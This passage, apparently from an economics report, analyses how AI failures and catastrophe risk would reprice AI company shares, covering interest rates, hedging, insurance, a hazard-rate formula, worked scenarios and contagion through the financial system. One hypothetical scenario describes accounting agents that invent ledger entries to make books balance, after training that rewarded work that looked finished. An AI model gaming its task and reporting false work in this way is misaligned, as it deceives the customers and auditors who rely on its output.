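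Even in the simple model, a high rate would not show whether investors expected disaster or plenty. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and shows that they affect prices in the same way, because extra money is worthless in both.

### Interest rates in 2026

Real rates in 2026 were high by recent standards but far below 31%. In an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but thought it was far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The 30-year rate had reached about 2.95% by 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

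A ten-year rate of 2.91% is about 0.9 points above the 2% that the simple model gives for ordinary growth. A 0.9% yearly chance of extinction, or about 9% over the decade, would explain the gap, as would a one-in-five chance that growth will jump to 30% for the last two years of the decade. But the gap may have nothing to do with AI. If σ is 0.5 instead of 1, the model gives a real rate of 3% for ordinary growth of 1%.

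So these rates are good evidence that few investors think explosive growth is certain within a few years, but poor evidence against smaller risks, even a risk of extinction as high as Evan Hubinger's estimate.

The increase during 2026 is also hard to interpret. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September came from real rates rather than expected inflation. That fits growing expectations of AI, but central banks were also raising rates, and Halperin thought that borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up. Companies could borrow heavily for this purpose without anyone expecting 30% growth or extinction.

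### AI shares as protection against AI

Danger from AI could even raise the price of AI shares. Someone who fears that AI will take their job might buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if that happens. Chen (2026) models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity*. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less to spend. The leap also raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends grow too, AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' grow by only 20%.

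The household values the AI dividends highly because they arrive when it is poorer. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the 25% loss. The table shows the price investors would pay per dollar of a company's current yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of the leap | Other shares | AI shares | AI shares if 20% of leaps cause extinction |
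|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.80 | $10.40 | $10.20 |
| 0.5% | $11.10 | $15.50 | $13.80 |
| 1.0% | $13.30 | $26.50 | $20.50 |

When the yearly chance of the leap is 1%, investors pay twice as much for AI dividends as for others. They pay more because they want protection against the leap, not because they feel safe. The chance of extinction lowers the price, since shares protect nobody in that case, but AI shares remain much more expensive than the rest.

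AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns that one of its propositions is wrong as written. The proposition is about whether households would try to block AI development, so it does not affect the prices in the table. A more important limitation is that the model assumes most people can't buy shares in the private AI companies that stand to gain most. Anthropic's listing weakened that assumption, and Chen's reasoning implies that the extra demand for other AI shares should shrink as more developers go public.

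The evidence that investors buy AI shares for protection is weak so far. Shares that protect investors should earn low average returns, but in Borri and colleagues' study, the shares most closely tied to AI use earned very high returns. Rising demand for protection could have pushed up their prices during that period, but so could good news about profits.

The protection also requires AI companies to prosper while other people lose. If a developer's model destroyed its customers' records, or a government shut the developer down, its shares would fall and offer no protection. Chen's model is therefore a reason not to infer from high share prices that investors think AI is safe, but it doesn't imply that those prices would rise after a reliability failure.

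### Ways to bring the losses into prices

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay in advance for harm they could not afford afterwards. They have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on harm they would never have had to pay for. If the 1% chance of $5 trillion in harm applied each year, a fair premium for the $4 trillion that the developer couldn't pay would be $40 billion a year. Shareholders would notice a cost that large, which is more than half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2026.

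The main objection is that insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful the developer is. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If skipping inspections doesn't raise its premium, it may take less care than it would with its own $200 million at stake. Insurers already struggle to assess AI systems, and no insurer could promise to pay $4 trillion.

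*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a narrower rule that would apply only to the few most advanced developers and to specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. It acknowledges that large developers would insure themselves through companies they own if the law let them, and that a rule nobody could satisfy would halt AI development. It suggests that developers form a mutual insurer, as nuclear power companies did. Each would have a reason to monitor the others' safety, but a flaw in training methods they all share could bankrupt the mutual and its members together.

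Liability for near misses would apply before a disaster, while the developer can still pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends making developers liable, whether or not they were careless, for harm from events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". A stronger rule would also charge them for harm that nearly happened. If the $5 trillion disaster had a 1% chance of happening and a near miss had a 10% chance, a charge of $400 billion per near miss would make the owners bear the $40 billion of expected loss that they otherwise would not.

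Such a charge would give a developer a strong reason to hide near misses. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins by its models, but a company facing a $400 billion bill might not have looked so thoroughly. Courts would also have to decide how close an event came to catastrophe, which experts might dispute for years.

Catastrophe bonds would give the market a price to watch. Investors in these bonds earn a higher interest rate but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. As with an insurance premium, the extra interest would set a ceiling on the implied probability of the disaster. If a one-year bond paid four percentage points more than a Treasury bond, the implied chance of losing everything would be at most about 4%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these bonds can draw on far more money than insurers have, but that the cover is expensive because investors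 must deposit the full amount in advance.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that a market in AI catastrophe bonds has not formed because nobody has found an acceptable trigger, the event that would make the bonds pay out. A bond that paid out whenever a major model went offline for a day might pay after a harmless outage but not after an agent had quietly corrupted hospital records. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites the CrowdStrike crash as a case in which such triggers did not match actual losses. No trigger would help with human extinction, because a bond that paid out only then would trade at the same price as a bond with no trigger.

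A government could promise to cover losses too large for private investors. This would protect victims, but a free guarantee would leave the developer's owners no more exposed than before. The government would have to charge the developer for the guarantee for its share price to reflect the loss. Setting a fair charge would require knowing the probability of such a loss, which markets can't supply.

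## Estimating how a future failure would reprice the sector

Markets don't supply the probability of a serious AI failure, so an estimate of its effect on share prices has to combine measured quantities with guesses. Working in a fixed order makes the guesses easier to see and the same loss harder to count twice:

1. Describe the event: what the system did, whose model it was, who suffered, and how soon outsiders will know the cause.
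2. Estimate the developer's fines, compensation and repair costs in dollars, and divide them by its market value.
3. Add a range for lost reputation. Past multiples of fines vary too much to reuse, so it is safer to estimate how many customers would leave and for how long.
4. Decide whether competitors would gain or lose, and by how much.
5. Revise the hazard rate.
6. Allow for regulation, which may slow growth, delay sales or stop them.
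7. Allow for amplification, meaning anything that pushes prices down further than the lost cash justifies, such as forced sales by investors who have borrowed.

For the sector as a whole, the hazard rate and regulation matter most, because they lower the value of companies that had no failure.

### The hazard-rate formula

The earlier formula for a share, V = C/(r − g), leaves failures out. Suppose that they arrive at a yearly rate h and that each permanently removes a fraction l of the company's cash. In an average year, failures then take away h × l of the cash, so investors should expect it to grow at g − hl instead of g. Putting that into the formula gives

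V = C/(r − g + hl)

Take a company with $4 of cash per share next year, r − g of 4% and l of 20%. If investors put h at 2%, the share is worth $4/0.044, or $90.91. Suppose a competitor then has a serious failure, and investors raise h to 5% for every developer. The share falls 12% to $4/0.05, or $80, even though this company has lost no customers and paid no fines. If new regulation also cuts growth by half a percentage point, the share is worth $72.73, 20% less than before the failure. The competitor that failed also loses 20% of its cash, so its shares fall by 36%.

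The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Fall from the higher hazard rate | Fall if growth is also half a point lower |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| h rises only to 3% | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| h rises to 10% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| Each failure removes 10% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Each failure removes 40% | 20.0% | 26.2% |
| r − g is 2% | 20.0% | 31.4% |
| r − g is 6% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
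| Both changes last only five years | 2.7% | 4.8% |

The repricing depends most on how long investors expect the danger to last. If they think developers will fix the problem within five years, the same rise in h lowers valuations by less than 3% instead of 12%. Companies with a small r − g are also much more sensitive, because their value depends heavily on distant profits.

The formula assumes that competitors gain nothing from a failure. If three similar developers each gained 5% whenever one of the other two failed, half of the 20% loss would cancel on average, and the fall would be 6.7%. The formula also assumes that the required return stays the same. If investors decide that failures are a systematic risk and require half a point more, the effect is the same as losing half a point of growth. Regulation might also make failures rarer. Rules that cut growth by half a point but brought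 h back to 2% would leave the share down 10% instead of 20%.

How much h should rise after a failure depends on how much experience investors already had. In the standard calculation for randomly timed events, one more failure raises an estimate worth n company-years of observation by about 1/n. A rise from 2% to 5% therefore fits an estimate worth about 33 company-years. Four developers observed for the four years since ChatGPT's release provide only 16 company-years, so one failure would raise h by about six percentage points if investors had no other evidence. A company that makes a well-understood product has a much longer record, so one failure should hardly change the estimate. The increase should also be smaller for competitors that are unlikely to share the cause of the failure.

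### Three worked scenarios

The scenarios use a developer that resembles Anthropic in early December 2026. It is worth $1.5 trillion, has yearly revenue of about $68 billion, and owes $70 billion for computing over the next twelve months. These figures are measured, while the required return of 9%, the r − g of 4%, the starting hazard rate of 2% and the 20% loss per failure are judgements.

Taken literally, the formula would require this developer to generate $66 billion of cash next year, almost as much as its revenue. The formula is therefore useful here only for estimating percentage changes, and it probably understates them, because more of a fast-growing company's value comes from cash it will generate in the distant future.

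The combined estimate is the product of the fractions of value that remain after each lasting change, minus one-off costs. Because h starts at only 2%, investors have taken little off the price in advance, so the price would fall by almost the whole loss when news of the failure broke. The tables leave out amplification.

#### A costly error at one business customer

An AI agent working for a bank could delete payment records and cause the bank to lose $2 billion. The developer might owe $50 million if the contract limits compensation to a year's fees, or the full $2 billion if a court sets that limit aside. Delta's claim against CrowdStrike, at about $500 million, falls between these amounts.

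| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and repairs | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.5 billion | Judgement, guided by contract terms and one past claim |
| Cash lost with departing customers | 1% for a year | 2% for three years | 3% for good | Judgement |
| Hazard rate afterwards | 2% | 2% | 2.2% | Judgement |
| Growth lost to regulation | None | None | None | Judgement |
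| **Fall in the developer's value** | **Under 0.1%** | **0.3%** | **4.0%** | Calculated |

Almost all of the high estimate comes from customers who never return. Even a 4% fall would be hard to distinguish from Anthropic's ordinary daily movements, which option prices imply are about 6%. If competitors worth $3 trillion in total won all the business that the developer lost in the high case, they would gain 1.5% from the new business and lose 0.9% from the higher hazard rate. If they won none of it, they would lose 0.9%.

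The shares could fall much further in the first few days. CrowdStrike's did before recovering, although its faulty update affected thousands of customers at once. Someone who has to sell within a week should use a wider range than the one in the table.

#### A defect in several developers' models

Suppose auditors find that accounting agents from several developers have been inventing entries to make the books balance. The developers had all trained their agents by rewarding work that looked finished. They withdraw the agents for retraining, and customers have to check months of accounts by hand.

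| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during repairs | $4 billion | $9 billion | $17 billion | Measured revenue; judgement about how much stops and for how long |
| Compensation and retraining | $2 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion | Judgement |
| Cash lost for good | None | 3% | 10% | Judgement |
| Hazard rate afterwards | 3% | 5% | 8% | Judgement |
| Growth lost to regulation | None | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | Judgement |
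| **Fall in each affected developer's value** | **5%** | **20%** | **38%** | Calculated |

In the middle case, permanently losing 3% of cash leaves 97% of the value. The higher hazard rate and slower growth multiply that by 4.4/5.25, which leaves 81.3%. One-off losses of $14 billion take away another 0.9%, so the shares end about 20% lower, mostly because of the hazard rate and growth.

Competitors would gain little at first, because customers couldn't tell whose agents were better. A developer that could prove its agents had not invented entries might recover quickly, but it would have to convince customers who had just learned that ordinary tests missed the problem.

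Banks could suffer directly, because they use the same agents as other companies. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. A bank might have to correct its own accounts in the same month that its borrowers discover errors in theirs.

#### An incident that halts deployment by law

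An AI agent maintaining a power company's software shuts down part of the grid for several days, and people die. The United States and the European Union ban the sale of all frontier models until inspectors approve them. Developers have no sales in the meantime but still owe their computing bills.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | Judgement |
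| Computing bills during the halt | $18 billion | $70 billion | $140 billion | Measured for the first year; judgement afterwards |
| Fines, compensation and repairs | $5 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | Judgement |
| Cash lost for good | None | 10% | 25% | Judgement |
| Hazard rate afterwards | 4% | 5% | 10% | Judgement |
| Growth lost to regulation | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | 1 point | Judgement |
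| **Fall in the developer's value** | **16%** | **40%** | **73%** | Calculated |

A year's delay lowers the value of all later cash by 8.3%, and the computing bill removes another 4.7% of the original value. The developer could pay for that year from the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its listing and private share sale, leaving $47 billion for wages and everything else. It could not pay for two years without renegotiating its contracts or raising money when few investors would want to provide it. Shareholders could therefore lose everything, which is worse than the high estimate.

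A competitor whose only business is AI models would lose almost as much, because it would avoid only the fines, compensation and repairs. A company with a fifth of its value in AI models would lose about 8% in the middle case. Chipmakers need a separate estimate based on cancelled orders.

The middle case also suggests a value for l in the formula. Someone who thinks the next serious failure would probably bring a halt should use about 40%. A rise in h from 2% to 5% then lowers competitors' values by 20% before any change in growth.

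### Concentration and forced selling

A fall in AI shares now affects almost everyone who owns an index fund. In October 2025 the IMF warned that the American market was more concentrated than in the dot-com period, with information technology making up 35% of the S&P 500 (The Irish Times, *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns*, 2025). The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* put AI companies at about half of the index, up from a quarter in 2022. The Bank chose its companies from the holdings of AI investment funds rather than by official sector, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth.

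If every AI company in the S&P 500 fell by 20%, the index would fall by 10% even if nothing else moved. Since the index makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, the world market would fall by about 5%.

Concentration spreads the loss among more people, but it doesn't by itself make AI shares fall further. When a share's price drops, its weight in the index drops too, so an index fund doesn't need to sell it. The fund has to sell only if its investors withdraw their money.

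Borrowing can force investors to sell when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the daily return of AI shares might hold $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If the shares fall 10%, the fund holds $180 of shares and its investors' money shrinks to $80. To get back to twice that amount, it must sell $20 of shares the same day. The Bank of England put the size of such leveraged funds in the United States at around $200 billion. If all of them doubled returns and that figure were investors' own money, a 10% fall would force them to sell $40 billion of shares. Ordinary exchange-traded funds are much larger, at $15 trillion, but they have no leverage target that forces them to sell when prices fall.

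Hedge funds may matter more, because their borrowing from banks to buy shares had grown by about 40% in a year, to a record. They had also concentrated their purchases in areas such as chipmaking.

Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, then regained part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England thought that hedge funds had amplified the moves by reducing their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets had been limited. It warned that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also sell government bonds. The episode is good evidence that forced selling happens and some evidence that its effects are short-lived. We can infer little from it about a failure that also made lenders doubt whether AI companies could repay their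 debts.

### Debt, commitments and circular deals

AI companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their own cash flow, according to Bank of England staff in *All chips in!*. They now borrow heavily. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) put AI debt issued between January and the start of October 2026 at about $450 billion. Morningstar reported that by November the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, had more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments. Those commitments include leases and guarantees that the companies would still have to honour if demand for AI fell.

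Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but the data centres it paid for may become outdated sooner if they can't support the latest chips. A company in that position depends on being able to borrow again. If lenders demanded 3.5 percentage points more in interest, as they do in a scenario the Bank of England analysed, refinancing $100 billion would cost an extra $3.5 billion a year.

Some suppliers have also financed their own customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and received commitments for $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If customers cancelled a fifth of the commitments, suppliers would lose $280 billion of expected revenue, almost as much as the equity investment.

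Circular financing deals also make losses harder to estimate in advance. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that they obscure how much demand for AI really exists. If a supplier's sales depend partly on money it gave its customers, an analyst who extrapolates those sales will overstate what the supplier was worth before the failure.

### How far banks would spread the damage

The ECB judged that a fall in AI asset prices would not materially affect euro-area banks through their own holdings, but could reach them through investment funds and other lenders they deal with. Kerbl, in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, found that American bank shares did not react significantly to AI breakthroughs, but small European banks' shares fell. These results are only weak evidence about the effect of a failure, because a failure is very different from a breakthrough.

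Kerbl also pointed out that five earlier reports by international and central banking institutions had not considered what would happen if AI failed to earn the expected returns. The Bank of England has since modelled a similar scenario, in which investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2%, with about half of the fall caused by more expensive credit and 36% by lower share prices. British banks would withstand this because they had already passed stress tests that assumed worse economic conditions.

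The 45% fall is an assumption, not a forecast of how investors would respond to a failure. If AI companies make up half of the American market and other shares fall by 20%, AI shares would have to fall by 70% for the whole market to fall by 45%. That is close to the high estimate for a legal halt and far more than a single customer's losses could plausibly cause.

Some banks elsewhere are weaker. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's adverse scenario, which is not specific to AI, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. An AI failure during a recession or a government debt crisis could therefore do more damage than the same failure in a calm year.

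### Adding amplification to the estimate

The estimate should separate forced selling from a higher cost of capital. Forced selling deepens the fall for days or weeks, and buyers can reverse it once the sellers have finished. In the middle case for a shared defect, shares lose 20%. If forced selling increased that loss by half, they would fall 30% at first and later recover to the 20% loss. The size of the increase is a guess, because there is no comparable episode to measure.

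A higher cost of capital can lower valuations for years. If investors required a return half a percentage point higher, the middle estimate of the loss in value would rise from 20% to 27% for a shared defect and from 40% to 45% for a legal halt. An error at one customer should usually add nothing to either the required return or the estimated loss.

### Signs of a lasting repricing

A repricing lasts only if investors change their expectations for later years, so the best evidence comes from forecasts, contracts and laws. The table compares what an analyst would expect to see in each case. It is based on judgement and the earlier cases, because no AI failure has yet clearly repriced the sector.

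| Evidence | Brief fall | Lasting repricing |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failure | Specific to one product, with a repair that outsiders can check | Unknown, or common to the way developers train models |
| Customers | Renew contracts and resume normal use | Delay purchases or bring work back to staff |
| Sales and spending forecasts | Barely change | Fall for several years ahead |
| Government action | Speeches and inquiries | Laws or suspensions with no clear end |
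| Borrowing by AI companies | Long-term loans remain available | Lenders demand more for months or refuse |
| Competitors' shares | Recover once the cause is clear | Stay low although their own models have not failed |

Spending forecasts deserve particular attention because they had been rising fast. According to the Bank of England, analysts expected in December 2025 that hyperscalers would invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by June 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. If analysts cut those forecasts sharply after a failure and kept them low for two or three quarters, chipmakers would lose future sales however their share prices moved in the first week.

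Public trust takes longer to measure. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named weakening trust and disappointing returns as sources of financial instability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Contract renewals are probably a better guide to trust than opinion surveys, because people often keep using products they say they distrust.

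AI share prices can recover even if the failure did lasting harm, because strong profits or lower interest rates may lift them in the meantime. Comparing them with the share prices of similar companies that were less exposed to the failure gives a better estimate of that harm, at least over short periods.

### Common errors in these estimates

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. A reputational loss measured from a past fall in share prices already includes the later failures and regulation that investors expected, so adding a higher hazard rate and slower growth for the failing company would count those effects twice. The scenarios avoid this by estimating lost customers directly. The higher hazard rate applies to competitors under either method.

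Another mistake is to take h from one kind of failure and l from another. A developer may have a minor failure every month, which makes h equal to 12, but if each destroys only 0.01% of its value, the yearly loss is 0.12%. Multiplying that h by the 20% loss from a serious failure would imply that the company loses 240% of its value every year.

The high column of a scenario is also more extreme than a reasonable worst case, because it sets every input to its high value at once. If five independent inputs each had a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as their high value, all five would be that bad only once in 100,000 times. But the inputs are correlated, because a failure that kills people makes large fines, lost customers and strict laws all more likely. The chance of all five is therefore much higher than one in 100,000, but still well below one in ten.

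Analysts may also err by treating high share prices as a sign that a fall is near. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) found that prices of risky assets were well above what its valuation models could justify. Two months later the Bank of England warned of a possible sharp correction, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. An index of chipmakers then rose by 97% in the first half of 2026. The warnings may have been right about how far prices could fall, but anyone who sold in response would have missed that rise. The ECB's remark that a "shift in the AI narrative" could cause abrupt repricing, quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), doesn't help with timing either, because it identifies a possible trigger without giving its probability.
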